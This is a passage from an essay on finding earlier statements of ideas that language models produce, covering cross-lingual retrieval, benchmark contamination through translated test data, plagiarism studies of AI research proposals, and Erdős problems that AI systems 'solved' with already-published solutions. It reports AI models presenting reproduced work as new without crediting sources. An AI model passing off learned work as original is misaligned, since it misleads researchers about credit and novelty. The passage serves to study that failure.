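If the search system can find the passage but the query misses it, the easiest remedy is to send many queries. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song et al., 2026) describes systems in which a language model rewrites a question or breaks it into parts before the search. Its example is someone who asks whether boiled seawater is safe to drink. The useful document explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils, and a model that first works out that salt is the problem can search for it. A model could likewise restate a moral idea as a rule, an objection to the rule, a story, and a piece of practical advice, and search for each version.

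Another remedy is to have a language model describe each passage in advance and then search the descriptions. In *Description-Based Text Similarity*, Ravfogel, Pyatkin and colleagues (2023) argued that ordinary embeddings are poorly suited to finding a text from an abstract description of its content, and they trained a model for that task. Tchuindjo and colleagues used descriptions to build their benchmark because they found it easier to extract one property from each document than to search for that property directly. For ethics, the description might state the principle a passage relies on in one sentence and its conclusion in another.

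Describing all 5 trillion tokens at the price assumed above would cost at least $2.5 million. A searcher with less money could use ordinary embeddings to pick out the passages that discuss right and wrong, and describe only those. This saves most of the cost, but the search will miss any passage that wasn't picked out.

These methods have improved search results, but the results are still not good. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists BRIGHT scores out of 100. A higher score means that more of the right documents appear near the top of the first ten results. Keyword search scores 14.5, and ReasonIR-8B, an embedding model built for such questions, scores 24.4.

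The judge model also needs a precise question. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to check factual claims by asking smaller questions about them. When a judge rated how relevant each question was to the claim, it gave nearly all of them about 0.9, including some that were barely related. Removing a question and its answer to see whether the judge's verdict changed was more informative. A checklist of yes-or-no criteria was also more reliable than a score from 0 to 10 for deciding whether a question dealt with a single point. A claim chart provides such a checklist, so the searcher can have the judge fill one in instead of asking how similar a passage is to the idea.

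### The Repugnant Conclusion before Parfit

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living. He pointed out that, on this view, ten billion people with excellent lives would be a worse outcome than some far larger population whose lives are all barely worth living. If each of the ten billion has a welfare of 100, their total is 1 trillion, and 1.1 trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a larger total. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

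Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1960 produced Parfit's conclusion, and a searcher wanted to know whether the corpus already contained it. Three books would come close to stating it. This example is hypothetical, and the rankings below are predictions, not search results.

Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907) that a utilitarian should want the population to grow past the point where average happiness is highest, until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. He did not go on to imagine a vast population with lives barely worth living.

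C. D. Broad criticised Sidgwick in *Five Types of Ethical Theory* (1930). He saw that utilitarianism could make it a duty to add people even if this lowered average happiness, provided the total rose slightly, and he thought adding them would plainly be wrong.

In the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927), J. M. E. McTaggart compared two individual lives. One was very long and full of knowledge, love and virtue. The other had hardly any consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He argued that the second life would have more value than the first if it lasted long enough. He expected some moralists to find this conclusion "repugnant", but he accepted it himself.

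| Query | Passage it would most plausibly find | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The exact string "repugnant conclusion" | None of the three | McTaggart uses both words, but not side by side |
| A vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one | Broad, then Sidgwick | Both discuss numbers of people and total happiness |
| Population should grow until numbers times average happiness is as large as possible | Sidgwick | This is his rule in other words |
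| It is wrong to add people if that lowers average happiness | Broad, and probably Sidgwick | Embeddings often ignore which side an author takes |
| A dull life that is barely good would be worth more than an excellent one if it lasted long enough | McTaggart | This is his comparison in other words |

Most searchers would start with the second query. Any relevant results would be mixed in with everything else that earlier authors wrote about population and misery, including a century of argument about Malthus and poor relief, and the query would probably miss McTaggart because his passage is not about population. Only someone who had deliberately changed the row for the beings covered, replacing many people with many years, would think of the last query. A language model could write such variations for every row of the chart.

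The judge would then have to decide how much of Parfit's idea each passage contains. None states all of it, so none anticipates it in the patent lawyer's sense. By the standard adapted from Spiesberger and colleagues, Sidgwick has a strong claim, since his rule and some multiplication give Parfit's result. McTaggart's claim is weaker, although his extreme comparison looks much more like Parfit's. To get from his argument to Parfit's, a reader must assume that welfare adds up across people as it does across the years of one life, a moral premise that many philosophers reject.

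Broad's passage would test a judge that compares arguments by their logic. Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, score two arguments by a weighted average of the share of premises they have in common and the share of logical consequences their conclusions have in common. Someone who accepts the total view might argue that a larger total is always better, that if so the vast population is better, and therefore that it is better. Even if we ignore the difference between Broad's milder case and Parfit's, Broad shares only the second of these premises. He adds that the bigger population is not better, and concludes that a larger total is not always better. The two arguments share one premise out of three and no consequences, so with equal weights they score one-sixth, where 1 means equivalent. Yet anyone who had read Broad would already know how the total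 view leads to its unwelcome result. The score is therefore better for judging whether two authors made the same argument than for judging what a model could have learned from one of them.

A present-day corpus would also contain four decades of writing about Parfit. Encyclopedia entries, lecture notes and blog posts would rank highest for the second query, and a searcher who read only the closest hundred passages would probably never reach one from 1930. Filtering by date is unreliable because a web copy of Sidgwick may carry only its upload date. But modern philosophers often name the earlier authors they know of. If the searcher tells the judge model to record every earlier author that a passage credits with the idea, the searcher may find Sidgwick, McTaggart and Broad through a modern footnote.

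## Searching across languages

A modern footnote can lead a searcher back to Sidgwick or Broad because people who write about population in English have read them. Fewer have read what German lawyers or Tibetan monks wrote, though the model may have learned from all these languages. Exact search does not help because it favours pages in the query's language, as Farid and colleagues' lists of matching pages showed.

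### How an idea crosses into another language

A model can pick up an idea from another language most directly through multilingual pretraining. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes an open web collection of about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 combinations of language and script, and close to half of it is not in English. A model trained on a collection like this could learn an argument from a Polish page and state it in English, even if nobody had translated that page.

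A human translation adds a second copy of the idea to the corpus, and a searcher can find that copy without knowing the original language. A translation can also mislead, as when some English versions of Mencius's well passage add a rescue.

Machine translation now produces copies on a much larger scale. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens of training text. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* describes a similar corpus of 1.7 trillion tokens in nine languages. If a Finnish passage in MultiSynt/MT matches a model's idea, the idea almost certainly appeared earlier on the web in English. The searcher can look up the English page because every translation keeps the identifier of its source. All 36 translations of a page count as one earlier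 statement.

The AI company Hugging Face released FineTranslations in January 2026. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), it contains English translations of web text from more than 500 languages. An English query can therefore find pages in languages the searcher can't read, if the translation preserved the idea.

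### Test questions that crossed languages

The clearest evidence that content learned in one language affects answers in another comes from benchmark contamination. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) translated the questions and answers of three English tests into seven languages. They trained two models on the translations, one language at a time, then tested them on the English originals. Training on the Spanish version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 63.8 to 80.6 percent. Training on the French version of MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, raised its score from 42.0 to 95.1 percent.

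An overlap check would have missed this, and checks on the models' output did little better. One check gave the model an English question and measured how much of the answer options it reproduced word for word. The original LLaMA model scored 10 percent, a model trained on the English test scored 73 percent, and the model trained on the Spanish test scored 2.4 percent.

*Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (Abbas, Shammaa and Awad, 2026) later found the same effect with a more distant language. Four small models all did better on the English MMLU test when their training included Arabic translations of its questions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 57.7 to 69.0 percent and Qwen's from 55.3 to 58.1. One contamination check designed for English text never did better than chance on MMLU, and another gave a strong signal for only one model. Part of the improvement may have come from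 the extra training itself, since models given more Arabic also trained on more text in total.

Abbas and colleagues then asked each question in English, Arabic and French and counted how often the model gave the same answer in all three. After full exposure to the Arabic questions, agreement rose from 27 to 85 percent for Gemma, but only from 24 to 31 percent for Mistral, which had gained the most accuracy. Consistency across languages is therefore a weak test of where an answer came from. A model could also be consistent because it understands the question.

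These experiments show that the transfer can happen, but not how often it does with moral ideas. Yao and colleagues trained models on each translated test 36 times, whereas a model might be trained on an essay only once. Their results were also inconsistent on a test of science reasoning, where training on some translations lowered the English score. A fact or a calculation may transfer between languages more easily than a chain of argument.

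### Translating the query or sharing the embeddings

A searcher can translate the query into each language of the corpus and search as before, or use a multilingual embedding model. Developers train such a model to give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so a searcher can compare an English query directly with a German page. The searcher could also translate the whole corpus into English, but this takes a lot of computing. Using language models to produce part of MultiSynt/MT, about 2.2 trillion tokens, took 3.1 million hours on A100 chips.

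Keyword search needs a query translated into the language of the text. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MLAIRE*, tested 33 search systems on short passages that translators had put into 122 languages and varieties. A perfect system would return every version of the right passage among its first 200 results. Keyword search returned 5 percent of the versions, although it found the one in the query's own language 93 percent of the time. The best embedding model returned 74 percent.

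*ChemCLIR-Bench* (Astaraki, Khodadad et al., 2026) measured the loss on more technical text, using questions about chemical patents in five languages. The best of the eight models tested put the right patent among its first ten results 74 percent of the time when the patent and question were in the same language, and 54 percent when they were not. Some language pairs fell well below that average. English questions retrieved the right English document 69 percent of the time, but the right German one only 18 percent. English and German are large languages with plenty of training data, and the collection had fewer than 24,000 documents.

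A model that does well in one set of languages can fail in another. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) reports a test in which models matched sentences with their translations in nine African languages, including Amharic, Yoruba and Swahili. EmbeddingGemma, the best model in the patent test, scored only 12 out of 100. mE5-large-instruct scored highest, with 91, but what appears to be the same model found only 9 percent of the foreign-language patents.

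The design of the two tests probably explains this reversal. In sentence matching, a model normally chooses only among sentences in the other language. In the patent test, the model ranked documents in all five languages together, and a model that favours the language of the question will rank mediocre pages in that language above the right page in another. Jang and colleagues found this preference in a closely related model. On a set of passages in 12 languages, it scored the version in the query's language above all the translations 99.9 percent of the time. A searcher should therefore search each language separately and read the best results from each, because English pages can crowd out the rest in a single list.

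Translated queries depend on good translation. *Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval in Tetun for Ad-Hoc Search* (2026) used language models to translate queries into Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, and translation quality varied with the model and the source language. Giving the model one worked example improved retrieval from Portuguese by less than one percentage point.

### Matching Buddhist texts

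The studies closest to a search for philosophical ideas are of Buddhist literature, which survives mainly in Sanskrit, Pali, Chinese and Tibetan. Monks translated Indian works into Chinese from the second century and into Tibetan from the eighth, and authors often reused passages without saying so. In *MITRA*, Nehrdich and Keutzer (2026) translated these texts into English by machine, used embeddings of the English to find passages that seemed to correspond, and then aligned the original sentences, which produced 1.74 million pairs. Of 100 pairs they checked by hand, 73 matched perfectly, 16 matched partly and 11 were wrong.

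They also trained their own embedding model, which works directly on the original languages, and compared it with searches of the English translations. Each search had to find the right passage among about 400,000 other sentences. The table gives the share of searches that placed it in the first ten results.

| Query and target | Keyword search of English translations | General embedding model on English translations | MITRA model on the originals |
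|---|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit passage, Tibetan version | 62% | 85% | 98% |
| Sanskrit passage, Chinese version | 28% | 51% | 96% |
| Chinese passage, Tibetan version | 31% | 58% | 87% |
| English question, Chinese answer | 5% | 26% | 78% |
| English question, Pali answer | 5% | 27% | 62% |
| Sanskrit verse, Tibetan commentary (three texts) | 8–25% | 8–37% | 26–77% |

The high figures at the top are for passages that are translations of each other, and the specialised model had trained on many such pairs. The last row is a better guide to a search for an idea, because a commentary explains a verse in different words and at a different length. Even the specialised model missed between a quarter and three-quarters of these passages. Passages by two authors who independently reached the same moral conclusion, one writing in Sanskrit and the other in Chinese, would probably be even harder to match.

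*What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) found that translating documents in modern languages changed the results of embedding search only slightly. But ordinary embedding models are trained on far less classical Tibetan than modern Spanish, so the searcher should check how well the model handles the language before deciding whether translation is worth the effort.

### Welzel's goods wagon and Foot's tram

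In a 1967 article on abortion, the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Most people think he should steer towards the one man. Foot contrasted the driver with a judge who can prevent a deadly riot only by having an innocent person executed. She suggested that the driver must choose between two ways of injuring people, while the judge would injure one person to help others, and that the duty not to injure is stronger than the duty to help.

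The German legal scholar Hans Welzel had published a similar case in 1951 in "Zum Notstandsproblem", an article on necessity as a defence in criminal law. A goods wagon breaks loose on a steep mountain line and races towards a station where a passenger train is standing. A railway official switches the points and sends the wagon into a siding, where it kills three workmen, as he foresaw it would.

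Suppose a model trained only on text from before 1967 described Foot's tram case, and a searcher wanted to know whether the corpus already contained it. The results below are predictions based on how each method works.

An exact-match search for "runaway tram" would not find Welzel's article, because it is in German. A literal translation of the phrase would fail too, because it would use *Straßenbahn* (tram), and Welzel's vehicle is a *Güterwagen* (goods wagon). A search for *Güterwagen*, *Weiche* (points) and *Notstand* (necessity) within a few hundred words of each other would probably find the passage, but only someone who already suspected a German legal source would think to run that search.

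Translated queries would do better if they described the choice and left out the tram. "A railway worker diverts a wagon so that it kills a few people instead of many" translates well. Legal terms are riskier. A translator who does not know the context may render "necessity" as *Notwendigkeit*, the everyday word, and the search would then miss the legal literature on *Notstand*. In a present-day corpus, the best query would be *Weichenstellerfall*, or "switchman case", the name German lawyers use. Translating Foot's wording would not produce this term, but searching for it leads to textbooks that name Welzel and sometimes Karl Engisch, who discussed a switchman's dilemma in 1930.

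A multilingual embedding model could match Foot's description with Welzel's directly. But Welzel's scene takes up only a few sentences in an article about guilt and the law, so the embedding of a long passage might mostly represent the law. In a present-day corpus, thousands of English pages about the trolley problem would rank above his article. Restricting the search to German would remove those pages but leave the German ones about the trolley problem.

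If the searcher did find Welzel's page, it would match only part of Foot's idea. The scene is similar to hers, though in one respect it is closer to Thomson's later version, in which a bystander rather than the driver switches the track. But Welzel asked whether the law should hold the official guilty, and German lawyers mostly treat the case as one of excuse, in which the killing is still wrong but the killer may not deserve punishment. Foot asked what the driver ought to do and why his case differs from the judge's. Welzel's scene does not include that comparison, so the row for her principle would stay empty.

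Avrohom Yeshaya Karelitz, a rabbi writing in Hebrew at about the same time as Welzel, posed the same choice without a railway. He asked whether someone may deflect an arrow from a crowd if it will then kill one person. To find his version, a searcher would need to search in Hebrew with a query that doesn't mention a vehicle.

### Texts that are hard to reach

A search can miss a text in the corpus because it was scanned badly. German printers long used a typeface in which one form of the letter s looks almost like an f, so scanning software may turn *Gewissen* (conscience) into *Gewiffen*. An exact search for the correct spelling then misses the page, although a model might still learn from it despite a few wrong letters. Searchers can add likely misreadings to their queries. Nehrdich and Keutzer avoided the problem in their training data by leaving out uncorrected scans of Indian texts,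 but this also excluded the content of those texts.

Many digitised texts have no published translation. Nehrdich and Keutzer report that only about 10 percent of the digitised Buddhist texts in Chinese have one in English. Machine translation can fill the gap, but it tends to be weakest where human translators have done least. Nehrdich and Keutzer's translation model was worse at Pali than at the other three languages, probably because their test relied on commentaries, very few of which have been translated into English. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with Luxembourgish. Software that reliably matches sentences with their translations in large languages does much worse in small ones, so people have to guide it.

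Translated text does not make up for a shortage of local writing. Idahl and colleagues found that models trained on Norwegian web text were better at completing idioms and answering questions from the national broadcaster's quizzes than models trained on Norwegian translations of English pages. Their English source also favours factual, formal prose over spoken, dialectal and local material. A moral tradition passed on through proverbs, sermons or village courts could therefore be almost absent from a corpus with trillions of tokens in the right language.

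A model cannot have trained on a text that nobody has digitised, but its training data may include a secondhand account of the idea. An anthropologist's English summary of a Yoruba elder's argument could be in the corpus even if the elder's words are not. Searchers should therefore look for reports about a tradition as well as texts from it, and ask someone who knows the tradition whether the idea is familiar there. They should also record which languages they searched and how, because "no match in English and German" is a much narrower finding than "no match".

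## How often expert searches miss earlier statements

Even experts in a tradition will not have read all of it. Nobody seems to have measured how often ethicists overlook an earlier statement of an idea, so the evidence has to come from patents, AI research and mathematics, where people routinely check for novelty and sometimes later discover they were wrong.

### Patents

Engelgau got his pedal patent because the examiner had not seen Asano's. Examiners have only hours for each application, so they are bound to miss some documents. Court records give a rough idea of how often granted patents are later found invalid. The legal scholars John Allison and Mark Lemley studied 299 US patents whose validity courts had decided between 1989 and 1996, and found that the courts had struck down 46 percent.

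That figure isn't the rate at which examiners miss prior art, because courts also strike down patents for other reasons, such as an inadequate description of the invention. Courts also sometimes disagree with the examiner about a document the examiner had read.

Patents that reach a ruling are also far from a random sample. Owners rarely sue over a patent that earns nothing. If an old document plainly anticipates the claim, the owner will probably settle or never sue, and if the patent is plainly sound, the competitor will probably buy a licence. Judges therefore see mostly close disputes, and they could strike down about half of those patents whether nearly all other patents were valid or nearly all were invalid. The competitor also searches much harder than the examiner did, because a single document can save it millions. To estimate how much examiners miss, someone would have to pick granted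 patents at random and search for earlier documents as thoroughly as a defendant would.

Moral ideas would have the same problem. People will search hard for the source of a model's most startling claims and barely look for the sources of the rest, so well-known cases would be a poor guide to how often ordinary searches fail.

### AI research proposals

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, ran a more direct test. They asked 13 experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to assume that AI-written research documents were plagiarised and to look for the sources. Of the 50 documents, Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the developers of two AI research systems had chosen the other 14 as public examples of their systems' work.

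The experts gave a document 5 points if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if much of its method was a mixture of two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed the overlap in 12 cases, or 24 percent of the documents. The figure is 36 percent if it includes six more cases in which they could not reach the authors. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 showcased examples.

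Other experts had already read one of these and missed its source. In the study that supplied four of the examples, reviewers rated AI-written proposals as more novel than human ones. One of the four matches a published paper part by part, but with new names. For instance, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" becomes a "resonance graph". The reviewers' task was to rate novelty and feasibility, not to find a source. Anyone who shows a model's moral idea to a philosopher should therefore ask who has said it before, rather than whether it is new.

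The instruction to assume plagiarism may also have made the experts too ready to see it. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered four of the scores by two points or more. They may have been biased too, since people are quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. But the experts had limited time, and Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate of plagiarism is probably higher than the one they report. The 24 percent figure is the share of documents for which someone found a source and its author agreed. It is not a miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 38 documents have a source that the experts missed.

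A second experiment separates finding a source from recognising it. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested several ways of detecting the copying.

| Method | Share of disguised papers detected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the source paper | 89% for both |
| GPT-4o, searching an academic database | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching an academic database | 51.3% |
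| GPT-4o, from memory | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1.3% |
| OpenScholar, an academic search system (36 papers) | 0% |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker (36 papers) | 0% |

The models usually identified the source when they were given it, so most failures occurred because the search did not retrieve it. These were easy cases, because each proposal copied a single paper. A moral idea could draw on several sources, which might not be academic papers or appear in any database that a research tool searches.

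### ClaimNov

Better recognition would still help. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu and colleagues describe ClaimNov, a system that improves recognition by checking a proposal one claim at a time. A language model extracts between one and four claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource or a result. ClaimNov has already done the same for every paper in a fixed pool. For each of the proposal's claims, it uses embeddings to find the closest claims of the same type in the pool, taking at most one per paper. A judge model then rates how fully each of these covers the proposal's claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (complete).

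ClaimNov converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and sorts them from highest to lowest as e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. It combines them with weights that halve at each step:

coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The claim's novelty is 1 minus its coverage. Suppose ClaimNov compares a claim with ten papers, one of which states it completely while the other nine are unrelated. Coverage and novelty are then both about 0.5. That novelty score is too high for anyone checking whether an earlier statement exists, because one complete match is enough to show that it does. However, a stronger judge model, not the score, decides the outcome. It reads the full list of claims, matches and ratings, accepts or rejects the proposal, and names the paper the proposal copies.

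To test ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues disguised 95 recent papers in four ways each, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring with a different theoretical starting point. ClaimNov rejected 367 of the 380 disguised papers, or 97 percent, and identified the right source for all but one of them. It rejected only 1.5 percent of 400 AI-generated ideas that contained something researchers later published.

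How often a check wrongly rejects ideas matters as much as how often it catches disguised ones. A rival check caught all 380 disguised ideas, but it also rejected 359 of them after the researchers removed the source from the pool, so it was rejecting nearly everything. ClaimNov rejected 18 in the same test. Much of ClaimNov's advantage comes from its list of claims. When the final judge read only the abstracts of the nearest papers, it wrongly rejected 11.8 percent of the later-published ideas.

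ClaimNov hardly had to search, though. Each pool for the disguised papers held at most 20 papers, including the source, and the system compared each claim with claims from up to ten of them, so it could check half the pool every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed pools limit what they can learn about retrieval. The 97 percent is best compared with the 89 percent that Gupta and Pruthi's models achieved when they were given the source, and someone searching trillions of tokens should not expect either figure. The 97 percent may also be inflated because the same model wrote the disguises and made the final judgments.

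Another of their tests used real cases where a conference reviewer had said that an earlier paper already contained one of a submission's contributions. ClaimNov ranked the reviewer's paper first in 21 percent of 160 cases, again from pools of about 20 papers. Choosing the paper whose embedding was closest to that of the whole proposal did better, at 37 percent. Human experts and an automated check can evidently disagree about which earlier work matters, even when the pool is this small.

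ClaimNov's list of claims resembles a claim chart, and a version for ethics could use the four rows of the chart for moral ideas. That version would need new tests, because ClaimNov has been tried only on AI research in English.

### "Open" problems with published solutions

Mathematics has the best record of what experts miss. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed unsolved problems in them and in his letters. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems on a website that marks each one as open or solved. By October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them as open.

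That month, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had actually found solutions that other people had already published. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, and Weil took it down.

Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has looked online for a published solution and failed to find one. They asked GPT-5 to search for published solutions to each open problem anyway.

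The solutions had escaped notice for reasons that would apply equally to moral ideas. Problem 515 concerns paths along which a certain integral stays finite. A 1984 paper contains a more general result that solves it, but the result is stated in different terms, and the paper doesn't mention Erdős or his question. Christian Pommerenke settled problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems. Even the published review of his paper does not mention the comment, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper of his, in German. Erdős and a co-author posed problem 339 in a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite, and nobody had read all of those works with that question in mind.

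GPT-5 could also repeat a published argument without citing its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked it about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. After several bad arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the whole result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was exactly the same as his. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new conversation, it named Alon's paper. Any searcher can easily make a similar check by asking a model for the source of an idea in a conversation where it hasn't just presented the idea as its own.

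### From nine new solutions to four

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. It returned 212 answers that its own checker marked as potentially correct. Of the 200 on which mathematicians reached a definite verdict, 137 were wrong, 50 correctly answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, and 13 correctly answered the problem he intended.

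The team found it harder to learn whether these solutions were already known than to check that they were right. They counted nine as new at one stage, five when they posted their paper in January 2026, and four in the version of 5 February. None of the decreases came from a mathematical error.

Nine of the 13 problems turned out to have earlier solutions. Aletheia cited the literature for five of these and solved the other four without citing an earlier solution, so it missed four of the nine. The sample is small, and the share missed will rise if more earlier solutions are found.

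Problem 397 shows how easily a solution can go unnoticed. Choosing n objects from 2n can be done in a number of ways that mathematicians call a central binomial coefficient: 6 for n = 2, 20 for n = 3, 70 for n = 4, 924 for n = 6. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of different coefficients of this kind equal another such product, with no coefficient in common. Aletheia found a formula that gives infinitely many. Its first case is

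20 × 70 × (the coefficient for 50) = 6 × 924 × (the coefficient for 49)

This works because the coefficient for 50 is 3.96 times the one for 49, and 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 6 × 924 = 5,544. Another team later found the same solution independently, using GPT-5.2 Pro and a proof-writing system called Aristotle. It then emerged that a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, had included almost the same question, and that someone on a web forum had complained it was "too easy".

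The other three earlier solutions were in equally unlikely places: a 2014 blog post that contained most of the argument, a comment on the page for a different Erdős problem, and a remark in a 1981 paper. Searchers tend to look where important results appear. An ethicist would be just as unlikely to look through exam papers, though an exam question about a patient who refuses treatment could easily contain the principle about when to challenge a refusal.

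In 1980, Erdős and a co-author posed problem 333 without noticing that its answer follows directly from a theorem he had published with Donald Newman in 1977. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at Cambridge, announced that he and a friend had used GPT-5.2 to solve it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user of the site where he posted pointed out the 1977 paper within hours. Barreto wrote that he had "fallen for this twice" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

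### "Subconscious plagiarism"

Feng and colleagues use "subconscious plagiarism" to describe a model reproducing, without credit, something it learned in training. The term applies even if the model didn't intend to copy and couldn't name the source.

Their most likely example is problem 1089. If a space of d dimensions contains enough points, the distances between them must take at least n different values. The problem is to find how many points are enough, and especially how that number grows with d. Aletheia showed that for large d the number is close to dⁿ⁻¹ divided by (n−1)!, where (n−1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n−1. For three different distances, the number is about d²/2.

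The researchers eventually found the answer in the 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai, who seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Aletheia never opens that paper in its written reasoning, but it repeatedly mentions an almost identically titled sequel that the Bannais wrote with Dennis Stanton. It would be a strange coincidence if the training data included the sequel and everything written about it, but nothing that conveyed the earlier remark.

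Even if a record of the model's reasoning shows that it did not look a solution up, the model may still have learned the solution in training, as Feng and colleagues note about problem 397. Only a search of Gemini's training corpus could determine whether it contained the solution, and Google has not released that corpus.

Dates can sometimes rule out plagiarism. The last solution removed from the list of new ones answered part of problem 935. Wouter van Doorn, a regular contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that it used the same construction as a comment he had posted on another problem's page on 20 November 2025. The model's training data ended before then, and Aletheia did not visit the page, according to the logs. The solution was not the first, but the model had not copied it from van Doorn. Feng and colleagues add that experts know the argument well, so the model may still have learned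 the argument's components from someone else.

They also warn against generalising from these cases. In their experience, mathematicians seldom publish a result that turns out to be old. AI systems often produced such results because the problems they solved were easy and obscure, and a person who had solved one might not have thought it worth publishing. The Decoder reports a similar caveat from the mathematician Terence Tao, that many of the easier Erdős problems have had little serious study.

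### Results that stayed new

In January 2026, Barreto and his friend used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, a question about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao called it a milestone, though he noted that people had already proved similar results in similar ways. Four months later, an AI system solved a problem that seemed much less likely to have an overlooked solution.

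In 1946, Erdős studied how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that if the largest possible count is written as a power of n, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

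Nine mathematicians checked, simplified and discussed the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They included Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, and Bloom, who had exposed the false claim in October. Neither they nor anyone else has pointed to an earlier disproof.

There are good reasons to think that no earlier counterexample exists. OpenAI's announcement quotes a 2005 book that calls the problem possibly the best known in combinatorial geometry, and Erdős had offered money for a solution. Anyone who found a counterexample would have known that it mattered and had strong reasons to publish it. Because most experts believed the conjecture, a published counterexample would have been very unlikely to go unnoticed. According to *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained*, in the newsletter theaivaults,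 the mathematician József Solymosi said that several specialists had tried to construct counterexamples over the years.

Those failed attempts are evidence that no earlier solution exists. Specialists who work on a problem for years read everything written about it, so their work includes a long and skilled search of the literature. Their failure also shows that the problem is hard, which makes it unlikely that someone solved it in passing, as the Bannais did with problem 1089. There could still be an unpublished solution, or one in a paper whose author did not see the connection, but either is far less likely than for a problem that almost nobody had tried.

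The same reasoning applies to other results from 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found in July with the company's model. The counterexample is a single explicit formula, which others verified by computer within a day. Anyone who had found such a formula earlier could have had it confirmed just as quickly. In November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude and released in a form that a computer can check. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the best-known open problem in mathematics, so it is very hard to believe that an earlier proof went unnoticed.

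A new result can still be made of old ideas. Alon and colleagues trace crucial parts of the unit distance proof to earlier work in number theory, some of it from the 1960s. Applying that work to this problem appears to be new, which makes the proof a combination in Boden's sense.

Even on problems that experts watch closely, someone may fail to credit the earlier ideas that a result uses. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by a model called Astra and said that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results relied on recently published ideas without properly citing them. One, about packing balls in very high-dimensional spaces, used an argument from a 2016 paper. The other showed that a certain kind of mathematical group exists,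 and the key step in the proof combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later changed the wording of its announcement.

*On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a complaint posted on Yeshiva University's website, says that the 2016 paper on packing "was surely used in training". It cites the similarity between the two texts and how little has been written on the subject. That makes copying plausible, though only OpenAI could check. For moral ideas, the episode suggests searching for each important step of an argument separately, because an unpublished conclusion may rest on a reason that has already been published.

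### What ethics lacks

Bloom's site gives each problem a number, a page and a place for comments. Someone who finds an old solution knows where to report it, and hundreds of people can check a claim of novelty on the day it appears. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved after October 2025, mostly by finding existing work. Ethics has no such list, so a nurse who recognised a model's principle about refused treatment from a 1994 training course would have nowhere obvious to report it.

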